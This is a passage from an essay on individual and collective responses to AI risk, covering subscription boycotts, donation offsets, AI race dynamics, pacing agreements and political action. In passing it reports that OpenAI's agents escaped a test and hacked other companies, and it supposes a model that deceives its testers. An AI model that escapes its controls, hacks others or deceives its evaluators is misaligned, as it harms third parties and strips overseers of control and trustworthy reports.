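Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, reply that buffers can't absorb every purchase. They cite an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more, an average of 0.76 per purchase. If some purchases have no effect, others must have a larger one, and a shopper seldom has reason to think hers is especially ineffective. They also recalculated an example that another philosopher designed to show negligible effects, in which a restaurant chain's sales stayed within a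 narrow range for ten years. Even there, they expected more than 0.08 extra chickens for each one bought. Norcross, an earlier defender of the expected-value answer, also thinks the attacks on it fail.

For AI subscriptions, Isaacs and colleagues seem closer to the truth. Demand for chatbots is much harder to predict than demand for Richard's T-shirts, and the engineer pays the company directly, with no butcher or wholesaler in between. Her cancellation almost certainly lowers the company's revenue by $240, but it is doubtful that this slows development.

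### Whether lost revenue slows development

AI companies can spend more than they earn because investors cover the difference. The Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* put OpenAI's expected loss for 2026 at $14 billion. If the engineer's company, with revenue of $26 billion a year, lost the same amount, it would be spending $40 billion a year.

If a $240 drop in the company's spending slowed its progress in proportion, that progress would be six parts in a billion slower. If AGI is four years away and this company's progress determines when it arrives, four years without her subscription would delay it by about three quarters of a second. On the earlier guess that a month's delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, that delay would lower the risk by about 1 in 700 million. With 8 billion people alive, that is about 12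 lives saved in expectation.

The estimate that cancelling a chatbot subscription saves twelve lives is probably much too high. Investors may replace the lost $240, and even if they don't, a competitor may still reach AGI on the original date. Chips also differ from chickens, because a company that is short of computing power can use the capacity freed by the engineer's cancellation to train its next model.

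A cancelled subscription could also cost an AI company more than the lost revenue. A commenter on *What would stop you from paying for an LLM*, a 2024 discussion, guessed that subscriptions were most valuable to OpenAI as evidence of growth and of people's willingness to pay. If investors value a company at 20 times its revenue, losing $240 a year makes it worth $4,800 less. If it then sells 5% of itself to raise money, it raises $240 less, which doubles the effect of the cancellation. But investors negotiate over billions of dollars and probably round off far more than $4,800, so Budolfson's objection is more convincing here than for the sale itself.

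Moving to the free version would deprive the company of the same $240. In 2024, *OpenAI Boycott Revisit* argued that users would give up little by boycotting paid plans because OpenAI's latest model was available free, with lower limits. The engineer would still use the company's chips, and might cost it money. But unless she deleted the app, the company could still count her among the users it reports to investors, and it would earn something from her if it showed her advertisements.

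Buying shares can give a company far more money than a subscription. In June 2026, Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* mentioned reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed papers that could lead to its first public sale of shares. If the engineer buys $1,000 of newly issued shares, the company receives about as much as it would from four years of her chatbot subscription. If she buys existing shares from another investor, the company receives nothing. Her purchase might raise the share price very slightly, which would help the company raise money later, but other investors would probably sell if they thought the price was too high.

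Owning shares in AI companies could protect her if they prosper by automating jobs like hers, but it would give her the same conflict of interest that Carlsmith has. Someone who thinks a company is dangerous has a stronger case for refusing to buy its new shares than for cancelling a subscription, especially if the company is short of cash, as Mowshowitz advised.

### Helping, complicity and fairness

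Some philosophers think a person can have reason to join a collective effort even if her own contribution changes nothing. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, rejects the assumption that an act has to make a difference in order to help. Many people vote to help a candidate win without expecting one ballot to decide the result, and Nefsky thinks they are right to see their votes as real progress towards that goal.

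She doesn't count every contribution as help, because some are superfluous. Her test, roughly, is whether the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. The contributions in Parfit's drops of water example pass this test. Ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man only an extra drop, which he won't notice. But as long as the cart might still end up too empty, anyone who adds a pint helps fill it.

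An engineer who joins a boycott of AI products helps if the boycott might otherwise fail for lack of members. That would be the case if enough cancellations could slow a company down or change its policy. If investors would replace any amount of lost revenue, more cancellations wouldn't achieve the goal, and hers would be superfluous.

Nefsky thinks the resulting duty is what Kant called imperfect, meaning people must do their part often enough but not every time. She therefore agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that one Sunday drive isn't wrong. The engineer could keep her chatbot and satisfy such a duty by acting against AI risk in other ways. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* questions this view. If the men in the desert feel exactly the same with or without her pint, it is hard to see why she should give it to them instead of drinking it.

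Others say they would cancel to avoid being complicit. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, imagines Carla, who is thinking of buying a dress that enslaved children made. The shop sells a million of these dresses a year and would stop only if sales fell below 10,000, so her decision won't change what it does. Katz argues that she would still contribute to the wrong. If ten thousand people throw rocks at a man and ten rocks would have killed him, each thrower helped to cause his death, although no single thrower was needed. But Katz admits that Carla's contribution is tiny, and concludes that complicity usually won't make a purchase wrong once everything else is taken into account.

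*Against Market Complicity* denies that buyers take on any responsibility for decisions they have no power to make. That seems too lenient towards someone who knowingly pays for slavery. With AI, though, people disagree about whether the company is doing wrong at all. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith that Anthropic probably does more good than harm has little reason to feel complicit when paying for Claude, while someone who thinks Anthropic is gambling with everyone's lives may refuse to pay, however small the effect of refusing.

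Fairness could be another reason to join a boycott. If many people gave up a useful tool to slow AI down, anyone who kept using it would benefit from the extra safety without giving anything up. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, reject a similar argument about each person's fair share of emissions. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, thinks such reasons can count, but only once there is an answer to the inefficacy objection. Someone who believes her pint of water is useless won't see pouring it in as doing her part. If she only wants to express solidarity, she could hold up a banner and keep the water, just as the engineer could keep her subscription and criticise the company online.

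### Boycotts that people have organised

QuitGPT, which began early in 2026, has been the largest campaign against an AI company. Tom's Guide reported in *QuitGPT is going viral* that the campaign asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, delete the app and switch to other chatbots.

People joined the ChatGPT boycott mainly for reasons other than AI risk, including political donations. According to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Donald Trump, and another $25 million to a group that opposes AI regulation. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* adds that some people joined because ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, used a tool built on an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. More joined after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon.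 But VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026) also quotes a prominent supporter, the historian Rutger Bregman, accusing OpenAI of continually trying to avoid safety requirements.

Nobody seems to have verified how many people cancelled. TechRadar reported more than 17,000 pledges early on, and Everything-PR reported 700,000 in June. The campaign's larger totals also count other actions. *Cancel ChatGPT* (Farrant, 2026) reported the campaign's claim that 1.5 million people had taken action, which could mean just sharing a message about the boycott. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* later reported 2.5 million, and put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. A sympathetic newsletter, *Raving Against the Machine*, later credited the campaign with more than four million cancellations. That is nearly six times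 the number of pledges in June, so it probably includes many people who took action without cancelling.

If all 700,000 people who pledged had been paying $20 a month and had stopped, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year. That is 0.6% of revenue for the company in the example. If progress slowed in proportion to spending, AGI would arrive about six days later. But many of them may have been using the free version, and some may never have cancelled. No one has published a measurement of the campaign's effect on OpenAI's revenue or behaviour.

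QuitGPT is also a weak way to reduce AI risk because it advises people to switch to another chatbot. If the engineer moves her $20 from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google, the industry has just as much money as before. Switching reduces the risk only if OpenAI is more dangerous than the company she switches to. A boycott of all generative AI, like the one Marcus wants, avoids this problem, but people would have to give up much more.

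QuitGPT deliberately asked for less. The campaign page Resist and Unsubscribe reports its organisers' view that the most effective boycotts in history were narrow and easy. Bregman made a similar argument from history. Michael Dickens, commenting on *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, objected that Bregman's only example was the Montgomery bus boycott, and that Bregman gave no evidence that it was an important cause of the end of segregation. The objection is fair, though Dickens wouldn't discourage anyone from joining QuitGPT. Successful boycotts are also easier to remember than failed ones, and studying only the successes can't show whether the failures were just as narrow and easy.

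People worried about AI safety had tried boycotts before, on a much smaller scale. adekcz stopped paying OpenAI after it dissolved the Superalignment team (*Cancelling GPT subscription*, 2024). In *Boycott OpenAI* (2024), Bayesian Investor conceded that lost subscriptions would probably never influence the company, and hoped instead to discourage good researchers from working there.

A boycott that kept one capabilities researcher out of the industry would do more than most boycotts could through lost sales. On the earlier estimate, one such researcher brings AGI forward by about six hours, as much as roughly 28,000 subscriptions at three quarters of a second each. But the boycott would have to be public and give its reasons, because a company can't tell whether a customer who leaves silently is afraid of AI or has lost interest in it.

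### Keeping the subscription and donating

Many people in AI safety advise individuals against boycotts. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Boycott OpenAI* thought that people who gave up OpenAI's products would hurt themselves much more than the company, and recommended using the most powerful tools available. The commenter also guessed that donating less than $1 a month to AI safety organisations would offset the harm of a ChatGPT subscription.

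The figures used so far give a similar answer. A safety worker who costs $200,000 a year for four years cuts the risk by 0.0013 percentage points, about 9,000 times as much as four years of the subscription adds. The engineer could therefore offset the subscription by donating about $88 ($800,000 ÷ 9,000) to safety work, or less than $2 a month. If doubling the safety field cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point instead of a full point, she would have to give about $880, nearly as much as the subscription costs.

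In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, Jeffrey Ladish (2023) was more cautious and matched the whole price. He expected to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years, so he gave $240 each to GovAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought offsetting was much better than contributing to a harm and doing nothing about it, and that it helped people notice what they were paying for. Offsetting won't satisfy someone who thinks paying the company is wrong in itself, just as a donation to an anti-slavery charity wouldn't excuse Carla.

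The engineer could also cancel the chatbot and donate the $240 a year it costs her. Whether she should cancel depends on how useful the chatbot is to her. If it is worth $500 a year to her, cancelling leaves her $260 worse off. She could make the same sacrifice by keeping it and donating $260 a year, which on the first set of figures would do about 12 times as much good as cancelling. If she hardly uses the chatbot, she loses little by cancelling and can donate the money she saves.

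Safety researchers have a stronger reason to keep paying. A commenter on *Cancelling GPT subscription* thought that effective altruists' work was too valuable to give up a tool that helped with it. If a researcher's time is worth $100 an hour, the subscription has to save only about 13 minutes a year to make up for the harm calculated above. Many safety researchers also study these models and could hardly do their jobs without using them. A researcher who keeps a subscription for these reasons can advise the engineer to cancel hers without contradiction, although the engineer may find the advice less persuasive.

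## Personal action compared with political and collective action

Cancelling a subscription or refusing a job changes one person's behavior, but companies and governments keep competing. Many people who work on AI risk think this competition is the main problem. Everyone might be safer if all developers slowed down together, but a developer that slows down alone falls behind. Social scientists call this a coordination problem. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies described their industry this way in an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints their complaint that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

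### Two companies choosing whether to pause

Suppose two companies can each race ahead or pause until safety research catches up. If either races, there is some chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both companies' profits. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

| This company | Its rival | Profit if nothing goes wrong | Expected profit at a 20% risk | Expected profit at a 50% risk |
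|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Pauses | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Pauses | Races | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Races | Races | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |

At a 20% risk, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It expects 8 instead of 6 if the rival pauses, and 4 instead of 1.6 if the rival races. Both therefore race and expect 4 each, although each would expect 6 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applied the term to the AI companies. A company that pauses out of conscience while its rival races loses more than half its expected profit, and the risk stays at 20%.

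A binding agreement can fix this by changing the payoffs. If a government fines companies more than $2.4 billion for racing, neither company gains by racing. If inspectors catch only half of the violators, the fine has to be more than $4.8 billion. Both companies end up richer under the rule than without it, so an executive can sincerely ask for regulation while racing.

At a 50% risk, a company no longer wants to race against a rival that has paused, because racing would bring an expected profit of 5, compared with 6 if it also paused. Each company will pause if it trusts the other to do so, but still prefers to race if the other races. With these profits, pausing alongside a paused rival becomes the better choice once the risk passes 40%.

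In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find both situations in a model of two states. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and vary how bad the states think a catastrophe would be. If the states fear losing the race more, both race. If they fear catastrophe enough, both pause without needing an agreement. In some cases in between, both would pause if they trusted each other, while in others the leader pauses and the state behind it races in the hope of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable moratorium are still limited but becoming more likely as fear of losing control of AI spreads.

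*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses while its rival races always becomes less secure. But this formula leaves out a catastrophe that would hit both countries. Whether a pause is possible depends largely on how much leaders fear that catastrophe compared with falling behind.

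Real companies can also watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced and by 4% if both kept pace with safety. Both would be better off keeping pace if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 6% a year, the difference between the growth rates.

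Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, they may settle into either racing or pacing, and at high risk, racing is no longer stable. The firms in the model care only about profit, so pacing would be easier if they also cared about everyone else. Pacing is harder if a firm can hide its most advanced AI, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

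Neither the engineer at the bank nor any one customer is a player in these games. But the players' choices depend on the size of the fine, the chance of getting caught and how much leaders fear a disaster, and a large group of people might change all of these. Safety researchers can help too, since faster progress on safety favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although in one version of the model racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as AI possibly can.

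### Whether effective altruism neglects institutions

Philosophers were arguing about individual and collective action in effective altruism before most of its members worked on AI. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan called the movement "profoundly individualistic" in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), her review of a book by MacAskill. Effective altruists ask how much difference one more donation or career would make, which takes everyone else's behaviour as given. Srinivasan thought this led them to treat the symptoms of global poverty and ignore causes such as debt, trade rules and exploitation. She also mocked their interest in AI, which she thought flattered people in Silicon Valley. Someone who disagrees with her about AI can still accept her criticism of individualism, and the coordination problem makes that criticism more pressing.

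Berkey (2017) defended effective altruism in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, and Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, summarises the defence as a dilemma for the critics. If a person's efforts would help bring about a valuable reform, effective altruism already implies that she should make them. If too few others will support the reform for her efforts to matter, it seems unreasonable to demand that she waste her time on it when she could be helping someone. Knowledge at Wharton illustrates the second case with a doctor on a battlefield, who should surely treat the wounded and not only protest against the war.

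Dietz thinks the critics have a better argument than this. He imagines two donors who can each give either to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people, or to a campaign for freer immigration. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. The campaign lifts millions if both donors support it, but achieves nothing if only one does. If both give to GiveDirectly, each does the most good she can given what the other is doing, but together they miss the chance to help millions.

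Dietz concludes that effective altruism is incomplete rather than mistaken. Its members should ask what they ought to do as a group, as well as what each person should do. They could then use what economists call team reasoning, in which a person works out the best plan for the group and does her part in it. She can hold back if she expects the others not to do theirs.

A defender could reply that effective altruists already plan together as a movement. 80,000 Hours now recommends careers in policy and advocacy, so Srinivasan's description fits its current advice less well than it fitted the movement in 2015. But Dietz also points out that effective altruists look for neglected causes, and politics attracts plenty of attention. Each of them may therefore keep choosing less crowded work, even when they could win a political campaign together.

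Expected value sometimes solves the problem without team reasoning. Suppose 1,000 people can each do one unit of good alone, or join a campaign that needs 600 members and would do 5,000 units. If the engineer thinks the number of others who will join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the 600th member. Joining then has an expected value of 5 units, compared with 1 for working alone, so she should join. Berkey's reply works well here. But if she is sure that only about 50 will join, she should work alone, and if all 1,000 people are sure of this, nobody will join and the campaign will fail. To avoid this, they need some way to find out that the others are willing to join.

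### Whether small personal steps weaken support for laws

A personal measure could do more harm than good if it made people less interested in laws. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI, so the closest evidence is about climate change.

A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding anything. For example, a government can have electricity companies put households on a renewable plan unless they opt out. The economist Richard Thaler, who helped popularise nudges, noted that the only source cited for one worry about them was an op-ed by George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. According to *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, two of Loewenstein's colleagues read Thaler's remark, and the three of them then set out to test whether nudges displace stronger policies.

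In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined they were policymakers. When they could only accept or reject a carbon tax of $40 a ton, 70% accepted it. When they could also choose the green energy nudge, only 55% chose the tax, either alone or with the nudge. In a repeat with about twice as many people, the drop was smaller, from 72% to 63%, and could have been due to chance.

In a later experiment, when the researchers described the tax as painful, offering the green nudge cut support for it from 45% to 26%, but offering a nudge about pensions had no effect. This suggests that people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The green nudge also reduced support among experts. Of 641 graduates of a public policy school, 76% supported the tax if they considered it before the nudge, compared with 59% if they considered the nudge first.

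These decisions were hypothetical, and they concerned nudges by governments rather than steps people take themselves. Seth Werfel (2017) studied personal action more directly and found that reminding people of how they had saved energy at home reduced their support for government action. Nick Chater and Loewenstein (2022) argued more broadly that behavioural scientists, including themselves, had focused too much on changing individual behaviour within the existing rules (the "i-frame") rather than on the rules themselves (the "s-frame"). They thought companies opposed to regulation had encouraged this focus. The oil company BP, for example, promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

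The comparison with AI is imperfect because several AI companies have publicly asked for regulation. Personal measures can also increase support for political action. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber (2021) found that focusing on their own green behaviour rarely reduced people's support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. Similarly, someone who cancels a chatbot subscription might start to see herself as a person who acts on AI risk, and then write to her representative.

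Whether displacement happens probably depends on how advisers present the small step. In the last of the nudge experiments, 60% of people supported the tax after considering the nudge. When the researchers first explained how little the nudge would reduce emissions, 72% supported the tax, and support for the nudge barely fell. An adviser who suggests cancelling a subscription could add that, on the generous estimate used earlier, going without one for four years would delay AGI by less than a second.

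### Contacting legislators

Wiblin and PauseAI both ask people to contact their representatives, and there is some evidence that this works. In a randomised trial in Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) arranged for constituents to phone some state legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the chance that a legislator supported the bill by about 12 percentage points. Members of Congress would probably be much harder to persuade to slow down one of the country's most valuable industries.

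Congress paid much more attention to AI in September 2026, after Coxon's warning and Amodei's call to slow development. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but expected slow progress. Some House Democrats wanted the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. But President Trump still opposed regulation (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). At the end of the month, after AI executives met Trump at the White House, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

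State legislatures have done more. New York, Illinois and California have passed laws on the safety of frontier AI. On September 3, five of the laws' sponsors published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The sponsors asked AI companies to immediately negotiate a framework for pacing development, with independent checks, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They didn't see the framework as a replacement for laws.

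If the engineer has time for only one letter, a state legislator may be a better choice than a senator. State legislators hear from fewer people, and some states have already passed AI laws. But a state can't sign a treaty with China, and it is unclear how much letters from constituents contributed to those laws.

### Protests, hunger strikes and a conditional march

Protesters have gathered outside AI companies' offices several times. A photograph in Ball's *The end is nigh* (2025) shows them outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. That September, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi began one outside DeepMind's. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other companies did the same. This demand was sensible for a coordination problem because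 DeepMind wouldn't have had to stop alone.

The hunger strikes attracted journalists, but the companies didn't meet the strikers' demands. A year later, Hassabis supported Amodei's call to slow development. The strike may have influenced him, but Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call too, and by then OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked other companies. A hunger strike proves that the striker is sincere, but it seriously endangers their health, so an adviser would need much better evidence than this before recommending one.

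Large protests can change policy. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held across the United States on April 15, 2009. More people attended where it didn't rain, and in those places Republicans won more votes in the next year's elections and members of Congress voted more conservatively. But those rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people and had allies in a major party. Protests about AI risk have been far smaller.

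Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they urge readers to contact their representatives, talk about the danger and join lawful protests. They also collected pledges for a march in Washington that would go ahead only if 100,000 people signed up. A conditional pledge helps solve the problem Dietz described, because people can find out whether enough others are willing to march before they arrange to travel. The book became a bestseller, but governments have not agreed to the treaty.

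### What the Pacing the Frontier letter changed

Earlier open letters collected many more signatures. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people called for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. AI companies didn't pause. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. The companies kept developing more powerful AI after this call too.

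Pacing the Frontier asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, which was less than the earlier campaigns had asked for. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day and more than 1,300 by September. Akrolsmir's copy of the first-day list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 were anonymous. The Decoder points out that the signatories didn't call for a pause and that they disagree with one another on many points.

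The letter was harder to dismiss because its signatories worked for the companies that would have to slow down, and many owned shares in them. They also gave up much less by signing than they would have by resigning. Someone who signs with a thousand colleagues is hard to single out, keeps her job and can still report what she sees. But the letter put little pressure on their employers, some of whom agreed with it. Amodei signed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios.

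Within two months, the heads of several leading companies were publicly supporting a slower pace. The letter's influence is hard to judge, because OpenAI had disclosed its agents' escape a week before the letter appeared, and Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The letter may also have made it easier for executives to speak by showing that their staff would support them. But companies can support slowing down without agreeing to do it. In the two-company example, each company can want a rule and still race until there is one.

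Such a rule faces large obstacles. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to AI, and that companies and policymakers feared losing the lead to China. Some people also oppose it because they don't trust the companies' motives. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect the profits of today's leading firms. Campaigners could answer some of these objections by asking for risk limits that apply to every developer instead of licences that only large companies can afford.

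### The November 2026 elections

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both campaigned in the US midterm elections. OpenAI's president, for example, had funded a group that opposes regulation. Democrats won both houses of Congress.

Some House Democrats had pressed for safeguards in September, so their party's victory may help safety campaigners, but it hasn't yet changed policy. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. When one party wins easily, a campaign group's win rate depends heavily on which candidates it supported, so the results are weak evidence that its money or volunteers changed the outcome.

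New members of Congress take their seats in January, and many of them haven't yet committed to particular AI bills. The engineer's letter may therefore matter more in the next few months than it would have in September. Writing it takes perhaps an hour, and she can do it whatever she decides about her job.

### When a career is a form of collective action

A career in politics is hard to classify as individual or collective action. MacAskill once helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. According to Srinivasan, he estimated that 1 in 30 politically ambitious students on her course had become members of Parliament. He then estimated how much money an average member influences and valued her attempt at £8 million, which implies that he valued a successful career at about £240 million. The choice was the student's own, but almost all of its value came from helping to direct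 what a government does.

Srinivasan doubted that expected-value calculations add much once effective altruists turn to politics. Someone can estimate the chance of winning a seat, but not the value of changing a whole society. The value of an AI treaty is similarly hard to estimate. Still, these calculations show why someone might reasonably attempt a career in which most people fail.

Alex Bores, one of the sponsors who signed the September statement, worked at the software company Palantir before he entered the New York State Assembly. His counterfactual impact is small if another legislator would have sponsored the same law, but it may be very large if nobody else understood the subject well enough. He also needed colleagues to vote for the bill, staff to draft it and campaigners to keep it from being dropped.

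The engineer could contribute without running for office by designing software and procedures for inspectors. A pacing agreement needs inspectors who can tell whether a company is secretly training a more powerful model. In the two-company example, raising the chance of catching a violator from 50% to 100% halves the fine needed to stop both companies from racing. Fudenberg and Koh also identify hidden progress as a threat to pacing, and better detection would make progress harder to hide. One person can do this technical work, but it has little value unless governments reach an agreement.

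Campaigners and policy staff also make each other more effective. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a legislature will have a workable bill ready when it wants to act, and a 10% chance that it will pass the bill if it has one. Hiring the engineer as a technical adviser raises the first figure to 60%, and a letter-writing campaign raises the second to 30%. She raises the chance of a law from 2% to 6% without the campaign and from 6% to 18% with it, so the campaign triples her effect. To estimate the value of taking the job, she therefore has to guess how many other people will write letters.

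## Whether researchers are the right people to advise, and how audiences respond

Much of the advice described so far comes from people who study AI or campaign about it, and many of them have no training in career advice, household finance or politics. If the engineer at the bank asks a safety researcher what to do, the researcher may understand neural networks well but have no expertise in the decisions she faces. Some people think the researcher should advise her anyway, while others think the researcher should only explain the danger.

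### Why a warning might need advice

People who learn of a serious danger to others usually have a duty to warn them, at least when they can do so without much sacrifice. American law recognises a narrow version of this duty. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her about two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

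The psychologist knew something that Tarasoff couldn't have found out herself but could have acted on if warned. By that standard, people inside AI companies have the strongest duty to warn. An employee who has watched an unreleased model deceive its testers knows something outsiders can't look up. An academic who relies on published papers is passing on public information, although most people haven't read it.

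A duty to warn doesn't obviously include a duty to advise. But a doctor who diagnosed a serious illness and then refused to discuss treatment would seem to have neglected part of the job, and Forlini made much the same complaint about Coxon. Hurricane forecasters can leave the advice to local officials, who decide who should evacuate, but nobody has an equivalent role for AI risk.

Safety researchers also know things that an ordinary careers adviser doesn't, such as which teams do good work and which jobs stay vacant for months. If researchers keep quiet, the engineer will still hear from recruiters at AI companies and from the entrepreneur who sells $39,000 shelters.

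### Where the researcher's expertise runs out

The engineer's decision involves several questions, and a safety researcher is the best person to answer only some of them.

| The engineer's question | Who can best answer it |
|---|---|
| How dangerous are current AI models? | AI safety researchers, though they disagree |
| Which safety teams need security engineers? | Hiring managers and specialist careers advisers |
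| Can she afford six months without pay? | A financial planner who has seen her accounts |
| Would a letter influence her representative? | Campaigners and political scientists |
| Should she have a second child? | She and her family, with a doctor's advice on timing |

Advice can do serious harm when it goes further than the science behind it. In March 2009, after months of small earthquakes around the Italian city of L'Aquila, a civil protection official told a television interviewer that the tremors were a favourable sign, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Some families who would normally have gone outside after a tremor stayed indoors. Six days later an earthquake killed about 300 people. A court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter, and an appeal court later acquitted the scientists but not the official. A safety researcher is more likely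 to cause needless alarm than to give false comfort, as the official did, but both mistakes can come from turning an uncertain forecast into instructions for a household.

Researchers can't be sure what helps even in their own field. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), which Luc Brinkman co-wrote, describes "hidden failure", in which a project attracts users, citations and funding but does nothing to reduce the risk, or increases it. Unlike a business, which eventually runs out of customers if its product is useless, a safety project may never get a signal that it is failing. The essay quotes Karnofsky, who told 80,000 Hours that the odds of his work doing good overall were probably worse than 51 to 49, though he was still excited to do it.

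The work can still be worthwhile at odds like these. If a job has a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is 2% of what certain success would bring. On the optimistic estimate that one more worker saves 105,000 lives in expectation, 2% of that is 2,100 lives. But the engineer would certainly bear the burden of changing careers, so an adviser should tell her how close to even the odds look to someone who has spent years on the problem.

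### Advice to strangers

Researchers can ask a friend about her savings, health and family when advising her, but they can't ask a podcast audience, and the same advice reaches listeners who should do opposite things.

Suppose 1,000 software engineers hear a guest tell them to leave their jobs and retrain. Fifty are well suited to safety work and would each gain the equivalent of $200,000, while the other 950 would each lose $30,000. If they all follow the advice, the gains come to $10 million and the losses to $28.5 million. Now suppose the guest tells them not to resign until they have had an interview, and 40 of the 50 and 95 of the 950 get one. The gains fall to $8 million, but the losses fall to less than $3 million, so adding this condition makes the advice worth giving.

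Some listeners may also trust the adviser too much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event about Soares's book. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and objections from Kestin and the audience for another 48. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

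People who knew the least about the subject changed their minds the most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The group's average estimate rose by 12 percentage points, and its confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest gain in confidence of any group. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

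People at every level of familiarity gave similar estimates before the talk, but the less familiar gave higher ones afterwards. If the newcomers had only been catching up with the experts, their estimates should have moved towards the experts'. They may instead have deferred to a persuasive speaker, but the groups are too small to be sure. There was also no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. The survey didn't ask whether anyone planned to change jobs.

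Most people reasonably defer to their doctors, who have licences and can draw on trials of many of their treatments. But advisers on AI careers have much weaker evidence that their advice works.

Young people may also overestimate how many advisers have reached the same view independently. Suppose a student thinks a plan is as likely to be right as wrong, and then five advisers recommend it, each of whom is right 70% of the time. If they reached that conclusion independently, she can be almost 99% sure the plan is right. If four of them are repeating the fifth, she should be only 70% sure. In a small community where a podcast guest, a fellowship mentor and several friends have all read the same essays, she could easily mistake the second case for the first. She can check by asking each of them where they got the idea.

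### What the adviser stands to gain

An adviser may want recruits, funding or status. A researcher at an AI company gains a colleague if an engineer they advise joins. 80,000 Hours' largest funder has long been Coefficient Giving, which also supports many of the organisations that hire 80,000 Hours' readers. Critics of AI companies have interests too, because campaign groups need volunteers and authors have books to sell. Anyone who studies a danger also looks more important if the danger is large.

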